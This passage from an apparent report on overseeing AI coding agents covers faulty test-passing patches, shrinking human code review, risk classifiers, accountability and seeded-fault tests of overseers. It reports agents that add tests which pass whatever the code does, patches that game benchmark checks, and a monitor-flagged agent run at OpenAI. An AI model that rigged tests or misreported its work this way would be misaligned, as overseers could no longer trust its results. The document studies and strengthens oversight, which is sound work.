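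The test runs every line of the function, so test coverage would be 100%. Twenty more tests with other discounts would pass too. To expose the fault, a test would have to change the price between the sale and the return and expect the right refund. An agent that assumed refunds should follow current prices would write a test expecting €22.49. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a new test can check more behaviour and still be based on the misreading that produced the faulty code.

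### How often test-passing patches are wrong

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent counts as solving an issue if its patch, or proposed code change, passes the issue's tests. The researchers took 11,041 passing patches by the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025 and ran them against stronger tests built with a model's help. They found that 2,184 of the patches (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

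In one of the issues, a program had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert the password and would have failed on one stored as a number. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

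Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 issues required details of the original developers' solution that a correct patch did not need. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 issues still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15% of the total. An earlier set of extra tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the measured fault rate depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

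METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench coding benchmark to review 296 AI-written pull requests as they normally would, without telling them who had written the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistent judgments. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

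The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. The figure of half therefore overstates the share of patches that were faulty. Unlike human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Newer agents still produce such patches. *PatchBench* (2026) tests repairs to security flaws, where a patch can stop a program from crashing but change what it does with harmless input. Without a check on the program's output state, the benchmark would have overstated the success rate of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol by 9.4 percentage points, and those of the other agents by 4.7 to 11.3 points.

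These rates come from benchmarks, and a team's own tests may be better or worse. Tests that the agent writes itself deserve particular suspicion. In *TensorBench* (2026), Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 checked agents' work for added tests that pass whatever the code does, and flagged them at rates of 25.5% and 17.9% respectively. Even a meaningful generated test is more informative when it fails than when it passes. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), 82% of rejections based on a failed generated test were right, but only 30% of acceptances based on a pass were.

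Developers can therefore rely on tests when someone who understands the requirement has written or approved them, the agent cannot change them, and they include cases that a plausible wrong solution would fail. For refunds, those cases are a price change, a second discount and a partial return. The developer still has to check anything the tests do not measure, such as whether colleagues can maintain the code.

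### When a wrong method gives the right answer

A correct answer is weak evidence that the method behind it was sound. In the fruit-fly case described by Passi and Singh, one fly with plenty of tracking data stood in for the whole group, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

For example, suppose five flies move at 6, 9, 11, 13 and 16 millimetres per second with the light on. Their average speed is 11, and an agent that measures only the third fly also gets 11. In the next video, the speeds are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 16, and the average is 10. If the agent happens to choose the fastest fly, it reports 16.

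The method would be wrong even if the agent always chose a typical fly, because copying one fly's data removes the differences between flies. Scientists need those differences to judge whether an effect is real or came from a few unusual animals.

The faulty refund function also gives the right answer whenever the price has stayed the same. A reviewer can catch this kind of fault by reading the steps, as the laboratory's team did, or by choosing an input for which the right and wrong methods give different answers. For the flies, that input could be a video in which the fly with the most data moves much faster than the rest.

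### Skimming for signs of trouble

Developers skim because agents produce so much code. One interviewee spot-checks an agent's analysis to see whether it missed any important files. Another compares the agent's stated reasons with its actions and reads the closing summary.

Reviewers who skim a change are good at finding structural faults, such as a missing file, an unneeded function or an edit to a test that should not have changed. They are much worse at finding a wrong line that looks normal. In the refund function, for example, "current_price" looks right, and reviewers will miss the error unless they stop to ask which price the customer paid.

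People may also overestimate how carefully they are reading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an invented AI tool. Other participants saw the same passages without labels, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

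Participants looked longer at the labelled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a 25-line passage, but made no real difference on very short passages. Eye jumps across code tend to be shorter when someone reads closely, but participants' jumps were the same length with or without the label. Many participants nonetheless said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

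The length of eye jumps is only an indirect measure of thoroughness. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the files but did not record who found them, so the extra time may have helped reviewers find more. In earlier research they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. The experiment gives reason to distrust what reviewers say about their own care, but it does not show that they missed more faults.

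The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some switched back and forth between the two to check that the code matched the prompt. Khojah and colleagues recommend making prompts available to reviewers on demand. In the shop, a reviewer who saw the request "fix the failing test" next to an edited test would have good reason to check the edit more carefully.

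### What happens to AI-assisted pull requests

In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied code review in open-source projects. They compared pull requests that people wrote with an agent, that agents submitted themselves, and that people wrote alone, all from the same projects and period. They also checked whether each human author had previously written any of the project's code. The table covers merged pull requests, with percentages calculated from the published counts. "Established authors" are the half of previous contributors who had written the most code.

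| Who wrote the merged pull request | Comments | Reviews | Average time | No recorded feedback from another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with an agent | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 days | 87% |
| Newcomer alone | 2.99 | 5.52 | 3.68 days | 23% |
| Established author with an agent | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.03 days | 61% |
| Established author alone | 2.58 | 4.98 | 2.32 days | 15% |
| Agent alone | 3.25 | 3.21 | 2.42 days | 2% |

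Newcomers working alone got the most feedback. Those working with an agent got the least, and their changes were merged after about four hours on average. But people almost always responded when an agent submitted the pull request itself. Reviewers may comment less on work with a human co-author because they assume that person has already checked it.

Gao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people use agents mainly for easy tasks, which need less discussion, but they did not compare task difficulty. They also did not link usernames that belong to the same person, so some of the "newcomers" may be regular contributors with a second account. That would help explain why their changes were merged so quickly.

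*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* cautions that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace, so a missing comment does not prove that nobody read the code. The number of reviewed pull requests also depends on whether reviews by agents count. In that study, 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, slightly more than for people's pull requests, but in 58% of the reviewed cases all the reviewers were agents.

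The pull-request data show that people discuss AI-assisted changes much less, but don't show that they let more faults through. To test this, researchers would have to count the faults that appeared after merging, comparing AI-assisted changes with others for tasks of similar size and difficulty.

### Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects

Some developers rely on the agent because they lack the knowledge to check it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to trust the model about libraries they had never used (libraries are collections of ready-made code). Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit".

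Learning a programming language properly before each small task would take away much of the benefit of using an agent. Trusting the agent's code is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm, or when the developer can check the result without understanding the code. For example, someone who cannot read Go can still check that a page displays the right customer's name.

The shortcut fails when the fault lies in something the reviewer does not know. Python's "round" function, for example, does not always round an exact half upwards. An €11.50 item at a 25% discount comes to €8.625, which Python rounds to €8.62. If the shop's till charges €8.63, a refund calculated in Python is a cent too small. A reviewer new to Python could read the call to "round" repeatedly and find nothing wrong.

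Good results can hide this lack of knowledge. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with weak web skills produced code as accurate as stronger students' code when they used the agent, but understood it less well. A manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which students were able to review the next change.

One interviewee gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. This helps if their mistakes are independent, since two agents that are each wrong 10% of the time would then both be wrong only 1% of the time. But if the request is ambiguous and both misread it the same way, their agreement is very little evidence that the code is right. Developers can get evidence that doesn't come from a model by asking a colleague who knows the language or looking up the function in its documentation.

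### Necessary adaptation or automation bias

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness, but they also see signs of automation bias in the way participants trusted agents on unfamiliar subjects. Two of the researchers at first disagreed about whether the behaviors were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, and they resolved this by looking at why developers used them.

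There is a good case for calling them adaptations. Developers in the interviews adjusted their checking to the stakes, reading production code closely and prototypes hardly at all. They would not have done this if they were simply deferring to the machine. In the eye-tracking experiment, the AI label made people spend more time on the code. Full reading is also an imperfect standard, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once merged.

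But a developer's reasons for taking a shortcut do not show how many faults it lets through. The need for shortcuts also depends on how much code someone decides to have the agent produce. A developer who can carefully review 400 lines a day has to skim if the agent produces 2,000. Smaller tasks or fewer agents would make some of the skimming unnecessary.

The charge of automation bias is most convincing when developers trust an agent's work on subjects they don't know well. They are then checking least where they are least able to notice a mistake, which is the opposite of adjusting to risk. Relying on tests is easier to defend, because a team can examine the tests, strengthen them and learn from the faults they miss. A developer who approves Go code because it looks legitimate has no warning of a mistake until something breaks.

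Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on how many faults remain and how much harm they do. If a team merges 20 test-passing changes a week and one in five is faulty, as in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, about four faulty changes get through when the team relies on the tests alone, and about two when a reviewer catches half of them. The shop could accept two a week in a demonstration, but not in its payment code. Its developer should read the few lines that calculate money and the tests that check them, and can skim the rest.

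## Dividing oversight across a team

After the shop merges a change, that change affects people who never saw the agent's work. The colleague who looks after card fees relies on the same rounding function, and whoever is on call has to fix the payment system if it breaks at night. The developer who started the run also knows only part of the system. Without the card-fee test, only the colleague would have known that the agent's first fix to the refund code was wrong.

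The developer also wants the change finished, and so is poorly placed to look for reasons to reject it. Many teams therefore require a second person's approval. That worked while reading code was quicker than writing it. Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that senior engineers reviewed juniors' changes faster than the juniors wrote them, so nobody had to plan for review to keep up.

Agents can increase a team's output faster than the team adds reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the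 share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

Review can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. Osmani cites figures from Faros, a company that sells into this market, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% because reviewers could not keep up. An organisation can instead decide in advance who may approve a change, which changes need human review, what automated checks run first, and how to release and undo changes.

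### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code itself. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe how a typical change gets from an engineer's machine to users:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a program that flags style problems and simple errors. A second agent, which has not seen the first one's conversation, reviews the diff.
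2. On every pull request, a fixed set of automated checks runs again on several platforms. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security faults. An open finding from either review also blocks the merge.
4. A classifier, a model that judges how risky the change is, decides whether it needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
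5. A merge queue repeats the checks on the latest shared code with the change applied. This can catch two changes that work separately but not together.
6. New features start behind a flag, a switch that turns them on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees use them first, then users who have chosen the latest version, and then everyone else.
7. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change, which means undoing it with another change.

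The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has only moved people's time from reviewing to repairing.

This process assigns people to the riskiest work, and the later steps limit the harm from a missed fault. Suppose the shop makes 200 refunds a day and releases the new refund code to 5% of customers first. A fault that affects every refund the new code handles would then affect ten a day instead of 200, and someone would probably notice it by the evening.

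Gradual release is much less effective against rare faults. If the code goes wrong only when a price has changed since the sale, and that is true of one refund in a hundred, there is about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that a three-day trial covering 30 refunds won't show the fault. The shop would most likely conclude the code was fine and release it to everyone.

### What the team's figures leave open

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the machines had been letting through many obvious faults, that share should have risen, so the figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

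The number of reverts may not have fallen. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 50, doubling the number of changes and cutting the share reverted by 40% gives 2,000 changes and 60 reverts. The review process also may not have caused the improvement. There was no comparison group, Claude may have become better at writing code over the summer, and a larger share of the changes may have been small and safe.

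The revert rate also counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo by reverting. It may not change if the team turns off a flag or fixes the fault with a new change. It also won't change for a fault that takes a year to matter, such as a design that makes every later change harder. He, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly at their company too, even as people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. They caution that this measure misses defects, incidents and poor maintainability.

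The revert rate also doesn't measure whether people still understand the code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang list building shared understanding as the second job of code review, after finding faults. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team holds that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That may do little harm while agents can explain and repair the code, but it would matter a great deal during an incident they could not resolve.

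Machine reviewers can also fail. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer and keeps a change to its instructions or model only if the reviewer's score improves.

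Paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so five votes may reflect the same blind spot. In paddo's logs, a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude 51 times, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. The evidence is rough because some of the bugs were in code added between the two reviews, a single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, and Claude judged which findings were real. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong. Still, the objection is sound in principle, and a second model costs little compared with a second person.

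### Sorting changes by risk

The classifier that decides how many people must review a change is the most consequential part of such a process, because people may never see a faulty change that it puts in the lowest tier. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how Meta sorts changes.

Meta's system, RADAR, uses a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. By default, a change written by a person can skip ordinary review only if its predicted risk is in the lowest 5%. For routine jobs that agents repeat, such as removing unused code, the limit depends on the job's record. Jobs on the approved list can have changes merged automatically if their predicted risk is in the lowest 50%, while the limit for other jobs is 20%. To qualify, a job must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have few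 reverts and rejections. A language model then reviews the change and must give a confidence score of at least eight out of ten that it is safe. Changes written by people are excluded if they affect code that falls under financial reporting law.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. But RADAR selects safe changes, so they should have fewer incidents whoever reviews them.

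An example from Adams and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Their risk model might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose ten of 1,000 changes would cause an incident. The 100 flagged changes would include six of the ten (6%), and the other 900 would include four (about 0.4%). Flagged changes would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident, even before any review. This kind of tier would also leave four of the ten harmful changes in the group that looks safe. A fair test would send a random sample of low-risk changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

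Anthropic now sells a version of its team's approach. The product's documentation, *Claude Approvals*, describes a policy file in the repository that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code. When several rules cover a change, the strictest applies. The tool reads the policy from the shared code, not the pull request, so a change cannot loosen the rules for its own approval.

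The author can count as one of the required people, so if a rule requires only one person, it may be that nobody else looks at the change. A team can also let Claude approve changes without requiring that Claude review them first. Anthropic's documentation lists these cases, but a manager who reads only "one approval required" could easily overestimate the protection.

For the shop, a policy might look like this:

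| Change | Who must approve it | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Wording on the returns page | Nobody, if the automated checks pass | Everyone at once |
| Layout of the returns page | The author | Staff first |
| An existing payment test | The colleague responsible for payments | Together with the code it checks |
| The refund calculation | The author and the colleague responsible for payments | A few customers first |
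| The structure of the live payment database | Two people other than the author | After a backup and a trial on a copy |

The rule about payment tests is the easiest to forget. Changing €17.99 to €18.00 in a test alters three digits and no running code, so a classifier could rate the change harmless even though it would disable the check that the lower tiers depend on.

### What other organisations require

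Few organisations have settled rules of this kind. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, as Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% applied their standards inconsistently, and 42% left the matter to each team.

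CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if code review appears to be in crisis. But some of the answers do not help its business. 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Requiring a person to review every change does not ensure that reviewers know enough to do it well. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system, and 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

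Adding an AI reviewer may not solve these problems either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company. Developers whose teams used AI review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. Teams under the most pressure may be the first to adopt it, which could hide a benefit. The strategies developers rated most useful were organisational support and resources for review, moving work back to the author, and saving reviewers' attention for what matters most.

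Some policies require a responsible person regardless of the risk. The Linux kernel project lets contributors use AI tools, but an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A person must review the code, add that line and take full responsibility. This suits a project that accepts code from strangers, because the maintainers cannot see how it was written and need somebody to answer for it. GitHub likewise advises developers that they are responsible for any code they commit and for understanding what it does.

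At the web development firm Tag1, the rule also applies to the review itself. Andrews's *Human in the Middle* describes having an AI draft comments that stay private until the reviewer has decided, line by line, which to publish. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* tells customers to require approval from a code owner, the person or group responsible for that part of the code. This is stricter than the lowest tier Anthropic's own team uses.

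Other organisations add human approval after something goes wrong. CodeRabbit lets most of its own low-risk changes ship without human review, but an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses that freedom until their record improves. Meta permanently blocks automatic merging for agent jobs that have caused incidents. These rules take little effort to run, but they apply only after harm has happened and someone has traced it to its source.

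*The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper, takes the opposite position. It argues that agents can now do everything human review is for, including spreading knowledge within a team, and that requiring people to approve agents' code is an unstable halfway stage. The falling share of human reviews at He and Agarwal's company suggests that this stage is indeed unstable. But showing that agents can replace human review requires evidence that they catch the faults that matter in a particular codebase, and falling revert rates are too coarse to provide it. Anthropic's practice is more cautious. Simon Willison reported that in July its Slack-based agent was landing 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes, while people still manually reviewed the critical ones.

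### Who answers for a failure

The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. According to Kerner, 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

Blaming the person who made the request is simple and gives them a reason to be careful, but it is unfair when they could not have prevented the fault. Suppose the shop's developer asks for a new returns page, the classifier wrongly decides that no colleague needs to review it, and the AI reviewer misses an error in the refunds. The developer had no say in the classifier's threshold and could not inspect the AI reviewer. An engineering manager had also set a target for merged changes that left four minutes for each review.

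The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position "moral crumple zones". They absorb the blame for a failure and protect the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Passi and Singh see this risk wherever companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise the agent. They cite OpenAI's announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks for permission and users can stop it at any time.

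They would divide the work between an agent's builders and its deployers. Builders should make it easy to trace a result to the steps behind it, and offer practical controls for setting limits before a run. For the returns page, this could be a pull request listing the assumptions the agent made about prices. Deployers should give overseers time and authority, secure a right to the records of an incident, and have someone independent review those records. If the shop can't get the AI reviewer's log from its vendor, it can't tell whether the developer, the classifier or the reviewer was at fault, and the developer is the easiest to blame.

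Passi and Singh also want oversight at several levels, so that it follows an agent's work from one person's use into systems the whole organisation depends on. An experimental script may need only its developer's attention. Once the organisation runs it every night to reconcile payments, somebody has to own it, watch it and decide when to switch it off.

When people share responsibility, they can each assume someone else is checking. Reviewers may already comment less on AI-assisted changes for this reason. The remedy is to name who is responsible for each duty. In the shop, the developer could be responsible for stating the task correctly and reading the money calculation, the payments colleague for the tests, the engineering manager for the review workload and the risk tiers, and the vendor for accurate records. Each would be responsible for something they can control. The Claude Code team's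 rule, "You land it, you own it", is compatible with this division if owning a change means monitoring and repairing it, and if whoever sets a bad risk tier is held responsible for it.

### The developer as a manager of agents

As agents take over more steps, developers spend less time on the code and more on deciding what to build and whether to accept the result. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly deals with failed checks and reviewers' comments after a pull request opens, so the author may return to find the change already revised. Murphy-Hill found that AI is also moving reviewers towards design and intent, and that they complain of authors who do not look after their own changes.

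This resembles managing people, except that a manager can ask an employee next month why they chose a design, while an agent's reasons may survive only in a trace that nobody keeps. The developer therefore has to know those reasons or write them down. Agents can also coordinate without involving people. O'Reilly tells of an Anthropic employee who had not yet dealt with a problem when a colleague's agent fixed it, and who found out only because her own agent detected the change.

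Managing agents well still requires the ability to read code critically. Practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) call review "by far the most important skill" and want to test it in job interviews. But developers may not want to do more of it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research which found that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week. If a developer's agents produced 40 pull requests in that week, the developer could spend about four minutes on each, or 15 minutes on each of 11 if the team let the rest merge without human review.

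Merging lower-risk changes without human review creates a training problem. Developers used to learn how a system fitted together by writing parts of it and reading each other's changes, and students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment understood less of their code when an agent wrote it. A team that sends people only the riskiest 5% of changes gives them the hardest cases without the routine ones they could have practised on. Bainbridge described the same problem among plant operators, whose manual skills faded as automation left them only the emergencies.

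A team can keep some of that practice on purpose. It could send people a random sample of low-risk changes to review, which would also show what the automated reviewers miss. Reviewers could record their own findings before they see the AI's comments, so that they do not simply confirm the AI's findings. Junior developers could review payment changes alongside the colleague responsible for payments and explain each change to that colleague before approving it. No study has established how much of this is enough, and all of it takes time that managers will be tempted to count as waste. The shop could start with an hour a week on the code that handles money, and make sure at least two people can explain how a refund is calculated without asking an agent.

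## Writing oversight as a requirement that can be tested

Suppose the shop requires a person to approve every deletion an agent makes in the live payment database. An auditor can check this in minutes by counting the deletions and approvals in the log. If there are 100 of each, the shop has complied, even if the developer approved them all without reading them and six of the deletions destroyed records the shop needed.

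This rule only requires a person to be present. The shop could instead require a result, namely that the overseer stops harmful deletions or the shop can undo them. Compliance would be harder to check, because someone would have to find out which deletions were harmful and what happened to the records, but the six bad deletions would count as failures.

### Meeting the rule and missing the harm

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let 40% of the overreaching ones go ahead. An auditor checking only for human approval would have found nothing wrong.

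*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with code. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read, run and change the code before handing it over. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so requiring reviewers to sign a statement that they are satisfied would probably add little.

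Checklists have the same weakness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of items an auditor might derive from Article 14, including whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI and whether there is a stop button. The shop could tick both items even if its developer catches no errors. An auditor could instead have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure whether they detect its errors and intervene. Such tests are expensive and their findings may not apply in other settings, so the paper suggests using them where a checklist leaves doubt.

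Rules that require a person to be present take little effort to apply and make clear who has to act. But a rule that requires a result lets a shop choose how to achieve it. For example, keeping deleted database records for 30 days might protect customers better than 100 human approvals.

Requiring a specific result can also show how much human work a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

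### What researchers propose, and how far they have tried it

Requirements engineering means working out what a system must do and writing it down in a form people can check. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, point out that the field has established methods for privacy, security and safety requirements but not for human oversight. Their method identifies responsibility gaps, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a system does. An analyst records how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see, then compares this with each person's authority and role.

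In an example from Mao and colleagues, a paralegal must approve an AI assistant's changes to contracts but cannot trace the reasons for them. They call this an accountability gap. To close it, they require the assistant to show its sources and the paralegal to verify that the evidence supports each change. By the same reasoning, the shop's prompt for the "reload test data" script would have to name the database. But the paralegal's duty to verify is still a presence requirement, because it sets no limit on how many unsupported changes may get through.

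Mao and colleagues tried the method with 24 people, 17 of them students. Each wrote requirements for two invented medical systems, the first with a standard method and the second with the new one. Participants agreed that the new method was more effective overall (4.33 out of 5 on average) and, less strongly, that it was more feasible (3.63). These ratings are opinions about a method that everyone used second, and the researchers did not compare the quality of the resulting requirements. *Navigating the Human-oversight Dilemma in AI-based Systems* (2025) proposes weighing several criteria to decide where human intervention is most useful, but it is research in progress and has not been evaluated in the field.

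Langer and colleagues report that a working group on evaluation at the 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany proposed measuring overseers' knowledge and mental load, the time they take to resolve a problem, and how well the AI system performs with and without oversight. The last of these comes closest to measuring a result. If the shop lost as many records with an overseer as without one, the overseer would not be reducing losses. Seminar participants also planned a software toolkit for testing oversight.

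*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the seminar, defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It offers a template for documenting who monitors a system, how they assess risks and how they can intervene, and includes completed examples for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Completing the template for hiring exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. Documenting a design this way can therefore reveal weaknesses, but the exercise did not measure whether overseers in any of the four fields catch errors.

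Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI companies report the share of seeded faults that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag.

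### A requirement for the live payment database

The shop could write the following requirement for any agent command that would change or delete records in the live payment database.

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who oversees? | The payments developer on duty, or a named deputy. Neither needs a manager's permission to refuse. |
| What must they see? | The database's name, how many customer records would change, some examples, the task the agent was given, and the date of the last backup that someone has successfully restored |
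| What can they stop? | The command, the whole run, and the agent's access to the database |
| How much time do they have? | 15 minutes per prompt, with no more than five prompts a day |
| How accurate must they be? | They reject at least 90% of harmful commands and at most 10% of harmless ones. |
| What if nobody answers? | The command does not run. The deputy gets another 15 minutes, after which the harness ends the run and withdraws the agent's access. |
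| What if a harmful command gets through? | The shop can restore the records within an hour. |

These conditions cover most of what an overseer needs under the earlier theories, and they add figures that the shop chooses. If the shop gets two such prompts a week and one in 100 is harmful, it faces about one harmful command a year. An overseer who catches 90% would let one through roughly every ten years. If restoring the records then works nine times out of ten, the shop would permanently lose records about once a century. The shop would find a 90% catch rate harder to accept if an agent sent it 100 prompts a day.

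The shop needs both accuracy figures because a developer who refused every command would catch all the harmful ones but make the agent useless for this work. Colleagues would soon look for a way around that developer.

Refusing an action by default when nobody answers works for deletions, which can usually wait, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that blocks fraudulent payments, where delay does harm. Ending a run must also leave the data in a safe state, so the database should apply all of a command's changes or none of them.

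The time limit should run until the agent has stopped. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. A test that measured only the time until someone opened the alert would have recorded a fast response.

### How to plant the faults

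A colleague who never answers these prompts could prepare the test by writing harmful requests based on real incidents and near misses, along with harmless requests that look similar. The harmful requests could include a "reload test data" script pointing at the live database, a clean-up of 12 duplicate accounts that would delete 12,000, or a correct deletion with no working backup.

Before the test, an experienced developer with unlimited time should try to pick out the harmful requests from the prompts alone. If that developer can't do it, the problem is in the prompts, and testing busier colleagues would only confirm this.

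During the test, the harness mixes the seeded requests with real ones at random times, including late in the day. The seeded commands must not be able to run, even if someone approves them. The harness records each answer and how long it took. If nobody answers a harmful request, the default stops the command, but the shop should not count that as a catch by the overseer.

The developer should learn the outcome straight away. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes airport X-ray machines that show screeners a message saying whether they found or missed a projected threat, or raised an alarm when the machine had not projected one.

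If seeded faults are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes how the US aviation authority planned to check for this. Screeners would look at both real and artificial threats, and the researchers would compare their hits, misses and false alarms on each. The shop could do the same on a small scale by replaying a few past incidents among the invented ones.

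Badly made test items can also distort the false alarm rate. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), AI models acting as approvers refused 16% of the harmless requests, but about 2% when the researchers set aside a problem caused by placeholder text in the test material.

### Why 29 faults

If the overseers' true catch rate were 90%, the probability of their catching 29 seeded faults in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Catching all 29 therefore supports a true rate above 90% with 95% confidence. Catching 28 out of 28 would not be enough, because the probability would be 5.2%, just over the 5% threshold.

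A good overseer can easily fail a test this short, because one miss is enough to fail. The shop can allow some misses if it plants more faults. In each version below, an overseer whose true catch rate is exactly 90% has just under a 5% chance of passing.

| Seeded faults | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
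| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

A shop that fails the short test has therefore not shown that its catch rate is above 90%, but the rate may still be 90% or higher.

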